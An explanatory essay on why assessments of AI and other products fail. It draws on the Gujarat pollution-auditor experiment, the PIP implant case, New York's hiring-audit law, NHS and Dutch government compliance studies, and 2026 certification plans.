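In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly after researchers changed who chose them, how they were paid and whether anyone repeated their measurements. No comparable experiment on AI assessments seems to exist. The evidence on algorithms consists mainly of counts, which show that organisations often cannot produce an assessment even where the law requires one.

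### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The change had four parts:

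1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

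Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Day-to-day variation in emissions could explain a single mismatch, but not this pattern. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up data.

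The table covers all the pollutants. Its percentages are approximate because they come from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

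Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit but often threatened to close those that exceeded it tenfold. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also enlarge the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

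The researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant. They followed the plants for only two years and note that auditors might eventually collude with the people who repeat the readings.

### What carries over to AI

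Providers choose and pay their notified bodies, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors. The AI Act has safeguards against shopping for a lenient assessor, such as Article 45's requirement that notified bodies tell one another about certificates they refuse. Tim McGarr of BSI, which sells certification, says in ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025) that the conformity assessment procedure derives from product testing rules based on impartiality.

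But Gujarat had safeguards as well. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. Misreporting was still widespread. Notified bodies may not behave in the same way, since they are larger and have more reputation to lose. But Gujarat shows that rules on independence are weak evidence of accurate assessments, and that somebody should repeat a sample of the tests.

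Tests of AI systems are harder to repeat than tests of smoke. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities that had a legal limit, but the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The auditors also mostly knew, or could easily have found out, that their figures were wrong, while an assessor of the chest X-ray software might honestly overlook the drain fault.

A bonus for accuracy would not help with an honest oversight. Suppose an assessor scores the software on the maker's test images and reports an AUC of 0.87, and a second tester gets the same result on the same images. The assessor earns the full bonus, although the software works poorly on patients without a drain. For the repeat test to be useful, the second tester would need new images from a hospital that the maker did not choose, and would have to score patients without a drain separately.

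### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with the CE marking. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, which is separate from TÜV SÜD, the company that audited Waymo. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

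According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. Purchase records could have shown which silicone the company was buying, and a laboratory could have tested an implant bought from a hospital. The court ruled that the law at the time did not generally require such checks, although a notified body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

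EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention unannounced visits.

The equivalent fraud with software would be to submit one version for assessment and sell another. An assessor can easily detect this by computing a short code, called a hash, from the approved file and comparing it with the hash of the file a hospital has installed. The drain fault is harder to find, because the approved and installed versions would both have it.

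### When there is no assessment to check

Checks on algorithms fail when nobody does an assessment, when the assessment is poor, or when people ignore a good one. Better auditors would help only with poor assessments.

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex and race, and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and examined 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

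The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives a score, so a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* is named after this uncertainty.

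Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The highest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Providers have similar discretion under the AI Act, since they can judge that a listed system poses no significant risk.

The duty is clearer in England, where health service organisations must not deploy a digital tool without safety documents from both the manufacturer and the organisation itself. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations. The 178 that reported how many tools they used had 14,747 deployments in total. A product used by ten hospitals counts as ten deployments because each hospital must assess its own use of it.

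| Safety documents | Share of deployments with data |
|---|---|
| From both the manufacturer and the organisation | 17.3% |
| From only one of them | 13.3% |
| None | 70.1% |

(The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) The study covers all kinds of digital tools, most of which may contain no AI, and a tool without documents is not necessarily unsafe. Oskrochi and colleagues write that more than 10,000 tools in use lack documented assurance. That number seems to apply the 70% to deployments they had no data on, since organisations reported how many tools were fully assured for only 9,292 deployments. The total number of tools may also be too low, because three hospital trusts said they used just three digital tools each, which is hard to believe of a modern hospital.

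A follow-up analysis by the same researchers offers some reasons for the low figures. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, according to BMJ Group's August 2026 press release, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. Each organisation had on average the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer, the trained clinician responsible for these assessments, and many of the officers had other duties. The original study found an average of 83 tools per organisation, which leaves about three working days a year for each tool. NHS England has opened a review of the two standards, as HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports, but revising them would not by itself give the officers more time.

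Dutch government bodies had similar gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public spending and policy, counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), organisations had not properly assessed the risks of around half of them, and only 5% were in the public register of algorithms. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) instead reports that almost half of the 120 systems in regular use had not been properly assessed. Either way, dozens of systems were in use without a proper risk assessment.

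Counts like these depend on organisations reporting their own systems. New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, a practice the state comptroller examined in a 2026 audit. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, according to City & State (2026). A rising count may reflect better reporting, more AI or both, and it does not show how many tools it leaves out.

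### When the assessment is poor

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find under New York's law up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Each audit gives impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8.

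The audits had serious weaknesses:

- **Invented data.** The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool rates people.
- **Other employers' data.** Auditors can pool data from several companies. An employer may therefore publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants.
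- **Missing groups.** In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In several, the applicants with unknown details far outnumbered the rest.

Missing data can change an impact ratio substantially. In an invented example, an employer's tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 225/700, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64.

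Gerchick and colleagues did the same kind of worst-case calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure was 28%.

One auditor gave tools a pass or fail on various criteria, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient towards the companies that pay it, or employers may withhold bad results, which would leave even a strict auditor with no published fails. A public register of every audit begun would help distinguish these explanations.

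New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, the department caught at most 6% of the problems. The problems concern compliance with the law's audit requirements, so the comparison does not show how many of the hiring tools are biased.

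The comptroller's review, published in December 2025, offers an ordinary explanation. The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

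The Netherlands Court of Audit went beyond published summaries and audited nine algorithms, each from a different government organisation. It used a framework it had developed in 2021, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access and backups, and ethics (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). Only three algorithms met all the basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022). The risks from the other six included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithm's performance.

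The Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to select the nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). They were therefore probably more worrying than average, and the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for Dutch government algorithms in general. The government also had no framework of basic requirements of its own when these organisations built their systems. The court still found weaknesses in systems that were already affecting people, and it named them publicly.

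### When people ignore a good assessment

Even a careful bias audit may have no consequences in New York City. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but somebody has to bring a case. Local Law 144 relies on applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, which is little help to someone who needs a job and would have to search the company's website for the audit.

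Gujarat's regulator had real powers, but before the experiment it considered the audits too unreliable to act on and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Plant owners went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. Poor assessments can therefore lead people to ignore accurate ones too.

Hospitals can also lack the means to act on what they learn. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* describes a study of a programme in which health service teams wrote safety cases about patient care, not AI. The researchers analysed 13 safety cases and carried out 143 interviews with staff and senior leaders. Writing the safety cases sometimes uncovered hazards nobody had known about. But leaders then had to decide whether to spend money on a hazard that might harm someone or on a problem that already had. A hospital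 that learns about the drain fault could face the same choice, although switching off a piece of software is easier than reorganising a ward.

The Dutch state secretary for digitisation responded to the 2022 audit by promising to work with the six organisations on the shortcomings. The court's 2024 survey had poor results, but it covered a much larger set of systems, so only a second audit of the same algorithms would show whether the promise was kept.

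### Provider, paid assessor or public authority?

| | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Complete: data, model and staff | Knows the system best, but may know little about where people use it | Wants to sell, but also to avoid recalls and lawsuits |
| Paid outside assessor | Whatever the law or the contract allows | Has seen many products, but may lack knowledge of the field | Wants to keep the client, but also its licence and reputation |
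| Public authority | Can be wide if the law grants it | Often short of specialists | Takes no fee from the company, but has a limited budget and many other tasks |

Self-assessment has advantages. The provider's engineers know where the data came from and which results surprised them. They can find problems that outside auditors have missed, as happened at BlackBerry QNX. Outsiders often know much less. *Null Compliance* points out that New York employers mostly lease their tools, and that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data.

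Self-assessment is also quicker and cheaper. A developer can test every new version of the X-ray software overnight, while an outside assessor may see it once a year. If a radiologist at the company suspects that the model relies on drains, a colleague can label a few hundred images and find out within days. Outside assessment of every system would be costly for small firms and occupy scarce experts with products that could do little harm. This is a reasonable argument for letting providers assess most Annex III systems themselves.

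The argument is weaker when the company finds a problem that is expensive to fix. The engineers who discover the drain fault may have to tell their managers that the launch will be a year late. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies can cut internal oversight with little notice to outsiders, citing Meta, which disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

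Public authorities avoid the conflict of interest over fees, but New York's experience shows that this does not guarantee a thorough review. Neither the city's department nor the state comptroller took money from employers, yet the department found 1 problem and the comptroller found at least 17 in the same documents. The comptroller's staff reviewed them more thoroughly, and the public learned of the difference only because the comptroller was responsible for checking the department's work.

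A sensible compromise would be to let providers test their own systems and have a public authority retest a random sample. The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities demand documentation and data but does not require them to retest any fixed share of systems. If they retested 20% each year, a product on the market for five years would have a 67% chance of at least one retest (1 − 0.8⁵). The authority would need its own test data, chosen by people who know the field. For the X-ray software, it would need images that no manufacturer has seen, taken from untreated patients.

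### Certification and auditing plans in 2026

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on what happens when people use an AI system. They argue that buyers cannot distinguish a careful company from one that merely advertises its care, so careful companies earn little for the extra expense. Publishing a system's weaknesses may even hurt a company, because competitors and opposing lawyers can use the information. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

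The proposed certificate would require evidence of benefit as well as the absence of harm, and would cover the whole setting in which people use the system. This is a better target than a benchmark score. A trial in an emergency department could show that the X-ray software rarely helps untreated patients, provided the researchers record which patients already have a drain. If they measure only average outcomes, they could miss this and repeat the original mistake.

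Independence will also depend on how the certifier earns its money. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires the auditor directly. A certificate that helps to sell products gives companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier, so its value would depend on random assignment, repeat tests or some other way to deter leniency.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. These requirements should make it harder for unqualified firms to sell certificates. But the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold one and still sell software with the drain fault.

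In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before knowing them. Unless somebody else assigns the auditors or repeats a sample of their tests, the companies will be in much the same position as Gujarat's plants before the reform.
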